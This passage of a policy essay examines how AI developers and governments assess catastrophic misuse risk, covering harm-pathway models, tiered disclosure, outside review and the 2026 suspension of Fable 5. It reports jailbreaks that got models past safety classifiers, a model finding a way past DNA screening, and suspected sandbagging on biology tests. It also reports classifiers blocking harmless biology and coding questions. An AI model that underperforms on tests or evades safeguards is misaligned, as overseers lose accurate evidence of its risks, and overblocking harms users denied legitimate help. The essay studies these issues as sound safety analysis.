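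He then supposed two test results for a future AI system. In a randomised trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who made a known virus was 10 percentage points higher with the system's help. A panel of experts also judged the attack plans that people wrote with its help to be satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the probability, and the figures assume no new protective measures.

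| | Yearly chance of such an epidemic, baseline | Yearly chance after both test results | Expected deaths a year, baseline and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 2,000 and 14,000 |
| Reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 2,000 and 8,000 |

Righetti states in advance which trial result would indicate a higher risk and roughly how much higher, which a bare verdict does not do. He concludes that an increase of this size would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths. That conclusion is disputable because the definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so it doesn't settle whether a 1% chance a year is too high.

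The breakdown also shows what a single uplift score would hide. In the model, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers much less likely to try than people with doctorates. He also estimates that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would still be working on it after three months and 8% after a year. An AI system that helps only very patient people therefore adds little risk, and a useful trial has to show what happens to people who would otherwise give up early.

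Many of the experts Righetti interviewed rejected the idea that one hard step blocks every attempt, which counts against the simplest form of the bottleneck argument. They described several imperfect barriers, so that weakening two at once can do much more damage than weakening either alone.

Righetti's model covers only a small part of biological risk, leaving out states, large organisations and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Its estimate of 0.15% is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey figure of 0.3% a year for the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic, but it is not a fully independent check because Righetti used data from the same survey. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the risk that his model leaves out, because the survey counted epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths from any human cause, while Righetti counted those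 with more than 10,000 deaths from lone attackers.

### When the steps depend on one another

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for cyber risk because they can account for dependence between steps, which simple multiplication leaves out. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which points represent variables and arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for each combination of its causes. In the four-step example, the assessor would add a variable for the attacker's skill, with arrows to steps 3 and 4. The network would then calculate the skilled and unskilled cases separately and produce the correct figure of 0.1 successes a year.

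Jackson and colleagues apply their method to phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into handing over passwords or money. They examine how AI affects the realism of the messages, the personal targeting of victims, the automation of the attacker's infrastructure and the volume of attacks, as well as what defenders can do with AI. Their evidence for the probabilities comes from benchmarks, red-teaming exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and other evaluations. The result is a risk estimate that assessors can revise when they get new test results. Jackson and colleagues present the case study as a demonstration of the method and do not propose a single threshold for release.

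Phishing is a favourable case because attacks are common enough to give researchers plenty to measure. A network for an engineered epidemic would have the same structure but far less evidence behind it. Modellers also have to choose which arrows to include, and if they leave out the one between skill and step 4, they will repeat the mistake the network was meant to correct.

### Fixing the pathway before the test

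Assessors can also use a pathway to design an uplift study. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights argue that results are hard to interpret unless researchers specify beforehand the attacker, the attack, the tools the attacker already has and the result that would count as too much help.

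Their own study covered all four CBRN areas. The participants had a little relevant education but were not specialists. For biology, that meant at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology and no completed biology degree. Each participant received a scenario with at least 100 casualties and had to plan a prescribed series of steps. One group planned with only a search engine, and another had the AI model from the start. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This design separates the model's help in writing a new plan from its help in improving an existing one.

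Technical specialists, who did not know which group a plan came from, scored each step for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success. Other specialists estimated the chance that security forces would stop the attacker at each stage. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

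A single verdict on "CBRN risk" would have hidden this difference. It could also easily have been wrong, since a study that looked only at the quality of the instructions might have warned of danger in areas where this study did not confirm any material uplift. The evidence concerns written plans, though, and a 30% chance that a step will succeed is only a specialist's estimate. Amazon also had a stake in the outcome, because its staff helped design the study and the findings informed its deployment decisions.

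### How far developers' policies name pathways

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. A policy scores 0% if it does not mention a subject and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. The highest score for risk modelling, their term for working out how a hazard leads to harm, was 41%.

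| Developer | Risk modelling overall | Publishes risk models for each area | Defines its method precisely | Has outsiders validate the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 41% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| xAI | 31% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 18% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | 25% | 10% | 0% |

xAI's policy divides a pathway to a chemical or biological weapon into five steps. Stelling and colleagues called this the leading practice in the industry, but the policy still earned only half marks for publishing risk models. For full marks, a developer must publish models for every area of risk, including pathways it decided not to prioritise, and justify its claim to have searched for pathways systematically. One published pathway does not show that the developer considered the others, and the developer may have chosen the one its safeguards block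 best.

No developer published a probability or severity for any of its pathways, or stated what combination of the two it would accept. xAI, for example, set a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but did not say whether it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster. Even with a perfect pathway model, such a developer would have no stated level of acceptable risk to compare its estimate with.

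These grades apply to policies, so a company may have better threat models that it keeps private. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Grading also involves judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a table from July 2025 that uses nearly the same criteria, gave Meta 69% for risk modelling and xAI 1%. xAI revised its policy that August, which may explain its higher score in the later study. Stelling and colleagues mention no such revision by Meta, so its lower score probably reflects stricter marking or different criteria.

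Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions about the industry. In December 2025, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that companies still lacked transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Meta with publishing more detail on its threat modelling, but still recommended that the company make its thresholds measurable.

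A policy can name threat scenarios without tying each release to them. Meta's policy names such scenarios, but Meta's verdict on Code World Model did not depend on them. A rule requiring developers to name harm pathways would therefore need to cover the argument for each release as well as the general policy.

### Guesswork and false completeness

Critics of pathway models object that the numbers are guesses, and Righetti acknowledges this. He had good data on how many people hold the relevant degrees, but he rated the evidence for laboratory success, how many people would try, and whether an attack would spread as low. He used terrorist case studies and a survey to estimate how long attackers would persist, then checked the result against studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership.

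Better research will not remove all of this uncertainty. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) pointed out that biological data are uncertain, that conditions vary from place to place and that much laboratory skill is hard to put into words. These problems make it difficult to set a baseline or measure uplift from it. Multiplying inputs also compounds their errors. If each of six inputs is twice its true value, the result is 64 times too high. Righetti's estimate of the risk after both test results ranges from 0.15% to 13% a year, and a developer could use the low end to defend a release that the high end would rule out.

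The best reply is that a verdict of "low" depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. Once an assessor has written a guess down, a critic can challenge that number without rejecting the whole analysis. Readers can enter their own assumptions into an online calculator version of Righetti's model, and his reviewers' lower estimates show how much the result changes when other people choose the inputs.

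Assessors who state their guesses as probabilities also have a rule for how far to revise them after a test, which they would not have if they had written only "low" or "moderate". Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives serious help at some step, and another thinks 50%. They run a test that flags 90% of models that do help and 10% of those that don't. If the test flags the model, the first assessor should move to 69% and the second to 90%. After a second, independent test with the same result, they should be at 95% and 99%.

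Comparisons are also often more reliable than totals. In the four-step example, the model quadruples the risk whether attackers make one attempt a year or a hundred. An assessor can therefore find out which safeguard removes most of the increase without knowing how many people will try. But this reply works only for inputs that someone can test. No laboratory trial will measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, and Righetti suggests that national security agencies may privately hold the best data on this. For such inputs, a figure like 1.0% can make a guess look more reliable than it is.

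The other serious objection is that a detailed list can look complete when it is not. Righetti classifies biological threats by five kinds of actor, five kinds of agent, four ways of acquiring the agent and four routes to harm. That makes 400 combinations. Many are implausible, and he analyses only a handful in a long report. He says so clearly, but a developer that wants to release a model has less reason to point out what it left out. Readers can also mistake a long, careful analysis of one pathway for an analysis of the whole risk.

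Stelling and colleagues recommend systematic techniques such as fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from an event to its possible consequences. These can reveal a cause or consequence that was missed, but not a disaster that nobody thought to start from. Developers' policies do little to fill this gap. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for their commitments to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

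A list of named harm pathways also goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A threat model written at the start of 2025 that assumed a person would direct each step would have needed rewriting before the year ended.

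Developers cannot satisfy a rule that requires them to name every pathway before release, because nobody can show that a list has no gaps. They could already meet a more modest rule that requires them to name the pathways on which their verdict depends, estimate each step, and state separately how much risk they allow for unlisted pathways. This rule would not settle who should read the result, since some pathways would be useful to attackers, but readers with access could at least see which finding ought to change the decision.

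## The view that pathways should be named only to reviewers

Suppose a developer writes down every step of a biological attack, with the attacker's chance of success at each step and the safeguard that limits the model's help. A reviewer needs this document to check the developer's verdict, but it would also show an attacker which steps most people fail at, where the model is most useful and which safeguard is most worth getting around. Adding detail to the pathway justifies the release decision more fully, but may also make the pathway more dangerous to publish.

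Proponents of this view want developers to publish their overall verdict on a model's risk but show the pathways behind it only to qualified outside reviewers. Few readers can judge whether an estimate for a laboratory step is realistic, so limiting the details to people who can should not weaken scrutiny much. Withholding a pathway is also easier to correct than publishing one, because a developer can release it later if it turns out to be harmless but can't take it back once it is public.

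The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns of *attention hazards*, in which publicity makes people aware of a kind of misuse they might not have considered. A report could do this by naming the part of weapons work that a model excels at, even if it left out all technical details and instructions.

The argument still allows some public disclosure. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* disclosed that a version of the model without safeguards had found a way past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, but added that the approach would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. Readers could learn what kind of hazard SecureBio had found and roughly how serious it was without learning how to reproduce it.

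### Three tiers of disclosure

The Forum's tiers apply to biological evaluations and came out of expert discussions among its member companies. They are precautionary, so information goes to a wider group only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create a hazard.

| Tier | Who gets the information | What they get | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, general field, broad methods, participants' expertise, models tested, safe sample tasks, main findings and limitations | Outsiders can judge whether the results are credible and compare studies |
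| Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities | Experts can criticise the work without the details reaching attackers |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for guarding against the model's risks, including government agencies where appropriate | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets | The risks of sharing even with trusted networks outweigh the benefits |

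A named pathway would normally go to the trusted networks. But the Forum recommends keeping threat models "mostly private" when the possible harm is very large. This makes sense as protection against leaks, but it means the fewest outside reviewers would check the pathways where a mistake would kill the most people.

The right tier can also depend on the result. A developer might normally identify the model it tested, but not if the test revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit. It could share the weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Some experts the Forum consulted want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the results are less likely to help an attacker. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level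 of risk, so the public would tend to learn less about the more dangerous models.

Developers have sometimes published too little even for the public tier. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at the biological tests in developers' model cards. Benchmarks, which are sets of questions a computer can grade, made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI could interpret the benchmark results, usually with the help of sample questions, but found too little information about the other tests to interpret theirs. Information hazards probably don't explain all of this gap, since the Forum recommends publishing safe sample tasks and enough about the analysis for readers to assess it critically.

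### Two experts and one published verdict

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and classed it as High for biological and chemical capability. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a new kind of test for novel biological threats, in a passage that Turner (2026) reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of the model without safeguards. The experts tried to get it to reveal sensitive, non-public information about existing and novel biological threats. OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts so that they would imitate an attacker who has no specialised knowledge and is still looking for a dangerous idea. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group.

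OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful biological insights. It published only the overall conclusion of the experts' internal report, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The experts added that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

A reader can reasonably conclude that two qualified people tried vague prompts and were unimpressed by the model's ideas. This is some evidence that an untrained person would not get a plan for a new weapon just by asking for one. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which a model can reach by enabling an *expert* to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. The testers were experts, but they were imitating an untrained person. An expert asking detailed questions over several weeks might get much further.

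The experts looked for sensitive information about both existing and novel threats, but the published verdict covers only novel ideas. A reader therefore can't tell whether the model revealed sensitive information about existing threats.

OpenAI also did not publish the number of attempts, which affects how much a negative result proves. If the experts had made 30 independent attempts and none had produced a dangerous idea, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10% per attempt. After 300 failures, that upper limit would be about 1%. And "weakness" does not mean that every attempt failed. Publishing the number of attempts or hours seems unlikely to help an attacker.

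OpenAI may have innocent reasons for treating the findings as too dangerous to publish even though the model's ideas were weak. Most of the ideas may have been poor but one or two worrying, or the experts' comments on a bad idea may have pointed towards a better one. OpenAI may also withhold all findings of this kind as a precaution.

How much a reader should infer from OpenAI's silence depends on whether it would have published harmless findings. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a test found something dangerous. If the developer withholds its findings whatever they are, that estimate should stay at 20%. If it withholds 90% of dangerous findings but only 30% of harmless ones, the estimate should rise to 43%. A developer can avoid sending this signal by deciding before the test what it will publish.

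Other outside testers reached different conclusions about the model's biological abilities. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the system card, Sequitur Research found large improvements over earlier models, while SecureBio found a mixture of improvements and declines. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised it was being tested and performed below its ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI had reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. The results could also differ because Sequitur tested simulated laboratory work and the two experts tested ideas. Readers who see only the verdict cannot look for signs of sandbagging the way a reviewer with the transcripts could.

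The exercise also falls short of what supporters of confidential review want. The two experts produced the evidence, and OpenAI did not describe anyone else checking it. If the ban on sharing details also applied inside the company, even the people who decided on release may have seen only the experts' verdict. This matters less here because the test was a pilot and OpenAI already applied safeguards for High biological capability. But a test like this would be a poor basis for ruling out Critical capability in a later model.

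### What reviewers have found

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows what outsiders can find with private access. The section, part of Anthropic's February 2026 assessment, concerned AI systems that carry out research without people. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's verdict was still an aggregate one, that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for all the other fields but did not explicitly argue that automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

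Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the assessment, some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also had material from a previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages redacted from the public version.

The survey mattered because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have ranged from 0% to 49%, a range far too wide to support "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%".

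Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with them, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence with Anthropic, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this. The survey's introduction also described it as a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could have encouraged reassuring answers.

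METR agreed with the verdict but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any relevant field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

This result supports confidential review, since METR found a counting error that readers of the public text could not have found. But METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Some of the evidence that supported the verdict despite the error existed only because people were already using the model. A few months without known incidents would be less reassuring for biological weapons, because attackers try to hide their work.

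SecureBio reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra early enough to change the release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. It tested versions with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers switched off, and with no biological safeguards at all. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only about 2% of one type of hazardous request, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

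OpenAI supplied an updated version on 6 November that refused every such request even without the classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the public release. The classifiers in the full product had blocked these requests throughout, so the flaw was in a second layer of protection, the model's own refusals. That layer matters if someone gets past the classifiers or if OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. A public verdict on the finished product could easily have failed to reveal the problem.

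MCNAIR, by contrast, had only public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. It agreed that the model probably had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests that mattered most, and only three gave feedback on help with chemical weapons. MCNAIR also estimated that the human participants in one automated design task had 2 to 10 times the resources given to the model, so the comparison may have understated what the model could do.

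MCNAIR also objected that Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but had disclosed no outside check of the chemical and biological risk. At a minimum, it wanted a third party to see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. It cited a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report to describe how this could work. MCNAIR could see from the public evidence how few experts there were, but could not check whether they had judged the model correctly.

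### Who controls the review

A developer that chooses its own reviewers could pick lenient ones. It may also control what they see and whether they can publish. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company remove sensitive information from the review and veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and allowed METR to publish its criticism. It had also let METR speak publicly about the review while it was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. But even an unused veto might make a reviewer more cautious. METR wants future agreements to let developers request redactions but not block publication.

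Anthropic's commitment to outside review is also weak. Its policy, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports. The Next Web reported that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose its board, can now demand an outside audit but had not asked for one. Anthropic's August assessment includes a review by Claude of the section on misaligned AI. Claude may catch mistakes, but it is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it.

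Some reviewers have adopted rules to protect their independence. SecureBio, for example, follows a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and has added its own rules. It does not accept funding that depends on its results, and it discloses whether a developer has paid for the work. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see these reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

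SecureBio withholds dangerous information. To decide what counts as dangerous, it relies on a set of hazardous questions that models should refuse, on advice from academics, civil society and governments, or on both, rather than on the developer's judgment. It also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. OpenAI's account of the two-expert exercise included no such statement, though one could have been added in a sentence without revealing a pathway. Reporting checklists or legal duties could require this statement from every developer.

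These rules do not remove every conflict of interest. SecureBio asks some companies to pay for its assessments, and a company that dislikes the results can hire someone else next time. SecureBio also helped with the biological tests and threat analysis behind Anthropic's February assessment, so it would not be a fully independent judge of that work. Few people specialize in both AI and biological weapons, and many of those qualified to review a developer have probably worked with one. Publishing several reviews, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra, helps because readers can at least see where the reviewers disagree.

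Government review could reduce a developer's power to choose its reviewers, but it can also be secretive. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still confidential in September. Participation was voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or disclose that a review had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

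The public therefore knew that the government had received Astra for review, but not what standard the government applied or whether the model met it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to release the framework. Officials may have good reasons to hide particular tests or intelligence about attackers, but those reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish the capability thresholds for their own models, and the Forum's tiers would make a biological test's broad methods and main findings public. The government could publish its pass mark and whether each model met it while keeping every pathway secret.

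## The view that an unspecified hazard is enough to restrict a model

Sometimes a model shows signs of a dangerous ability before anyone has worked out how an attacker would use it. Outside reviewers then have no specific pathway to check. On the precautionary view, a developer or government should still restrict the model if the possible harm is catastrophic and permanent. The restriction could be a broad classifier, a delay or, for a model already in use, withdrawal.

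People often act on a hazard before they have pinned it down. Someone who smells gas leaves the house before looking for the leak, because leaving is a small inconvenience and staying could be fatal. But they need some evidence of a leak, such as the smell. Nobody can completely rule out a leak in any house, so if the possibility alone were reason enough to leave, no one could stay indoors. With an AI model, the evidence might be expert-level scores on biology tests, or a report that someone has got past the safeguards.

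A developer that waits for a named pathway also relies on its own staff to find the pathway before an attacker does. If they miss it, the first clear evidence could be the attack itself. Because nobody can undo an epidemic, it is safer to add a safeguard early and loosen it if it turns out to be unnecessary.

### How developers have used the argument

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It had not concluded that the model was over the threshold, and the uplift in its planning trial was slightly below the level it had set. That July, OpenAI took a similar approach to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with many steps, and treated it as High for biology and chemistry as a precaution. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the reason, that the system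 could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

Google DeepMind and xAI had made similar announcements by August, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog. Until that spring, AI companies had defended their releases by saying that their models lacked dangerous abilities. The post argues that the companies had not shown this for biology, even for the previous generation of models. If that is right, a company that took "cannot rule it out" seriously would have added safeguards earlier.

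All four companies had a class of harm and a type of attacker in mind, so they knew the general kind of hazard. All four released their models. Precaution affected the models' protections, which varied in quality. The post found decent evidence for Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers but almost no information about Google DeepMind's safeguards. It also reported that xAI's model did not refuse direct requests about making a known nerve agent.

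When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

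### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It made Fable 5 available to the public with classifiers that block most cybersecurity tasks.

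Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury Secretary on Thursday 11 June to say that Anthropic's models could be jailbroken.

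Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks in which the government failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

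According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Two news agencies later saw copies and described them differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the letter apparently identified a possible user, which is only the first part of a threat pathway, without explaining what the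 models would help that user do.

Officials gave other reasons to the press. Fortune (2026) reported that they insisted the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, even after Anthropic argued that other models could do the same. One official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

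They also described different conditions for ending the suspension. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the bypass, according to Tom's Hardware. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Anthropic could meet the first condition by improving a classifier but had no control over the second.

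The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless gives the best defence of the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed a jailbreak could put dangerous capabilities in foreign hands, the argument goes, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions afterwards. Other lawyers doubted that the government had the authority to issue the order. Export control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how people normally use AI models.

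Anthropic objected mainly that the bypass was trivial. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic also said that testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no company could release a frontier model. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with published technical grounds.

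Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which more than 80 security executives and experts signed. They wrote that any model meant to write secure code must be able to recognise insecure code, and that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the results. They asked that any regulation rest on scientific evaluation and democratic rule-making, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than safety requires. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, but only the Mythos models could turn that into a fully autonomous attack.

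Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*, citing Reuters, quoted a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. His public statement, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, mentioned analysis and approval but no particular hazard.

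By then, Anthropic had tested eight other models on the exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce it. It had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

On the public evidence, the government had good reason to investigate the bypass quickly but a poor case for keeping Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. The most useful test was to try the same requests on other models. Anthropic said it had confirmed by the evening of 12 June that the capability was widely available, and officials could presumably have checked this within days. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, but the security experts independently made the same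 point about other models.

### What vague danger claims cost

Critics think developers invite this kind of intervention by describing their own products as dangerous. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote in a post that if a company keeps calling its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous for broad release.

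An anonymous biologist makes a similar case in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post in a newsletter. The biologist complains that Fable 5's launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and fears that governments will impose similar limits on every model. The biologist argues that any technology can do harm, so anyone who wants strong regulation must show that this one has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. Companies generally build products to satisfy customers, the biologist reasons, so people should start by assuming that those products are not dangerous enough to need restrictions in advance.

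This is a reasonable starting point for cars and drugs, which cause harm one accident at a time and give manufacturers a chance to learn. It is less reassuring when the first harm could be a pandemic. Anthropic also found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, so it did not rely only on an imagined scenario.

The biologist's complaint about overblocking has more support. Anthropic removed most of the biology blocks within two months and still considered the model safe, which suggests that most of the blocked questions were harmless. It did this by rewriting the classifier's rules, with expert advice, to distinguish harmful from harmless uses in detail. A developer needs to block less when it understands a hazard better.

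The same happened in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the later model blocks 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because users can now ask it to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June.

When the government does not specify a hazard, it is also hard to judge who should have access. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first offered it only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said on X that he accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported.

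### Working out when to restrict

The precautionary argument can be written as a decision rule. Restrict the model when

$$p \times H > B$$

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size and *B* is the benefit lost through the restriction. More precisely, *p* should be the part of the probability that the restriction would remove. Suppose a restriction would cost users $200 million in lost benefits and lower the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000.

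| Assumed harm | Expected harm avoided | Decision | Value of *p* at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100,000 | Release | 1 in 5 |
| $200 billion | $20 million | Release | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | Restrict | 1 in 50,000 |
| $1,000 trillion | $100 billion | Restrict | 1 in 5 million |

The facts about the model are the same in every row. The decision changes because the assessor imagined a larger disaster, and little limits how large a disaster the assessor can imagine when the hazard is unnamed. If *H* is large enough, the rule would restrict every model and much ordinary biology teaching. The precautionary view therefore requires a credible sign of danger as well as a frightening possibility.

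Defining *p* as the part that the restriction removes also limits the rule. If attackers can get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, suspending Fable 5 removes almost none of the risk, however large *H* is. A defender of the order could answer that one bypass may be a sign of others, and the next might give attackers much more help. That is a fair reason to test the safeguards again, though the thousands of hours of earlier testing weaken the argument.

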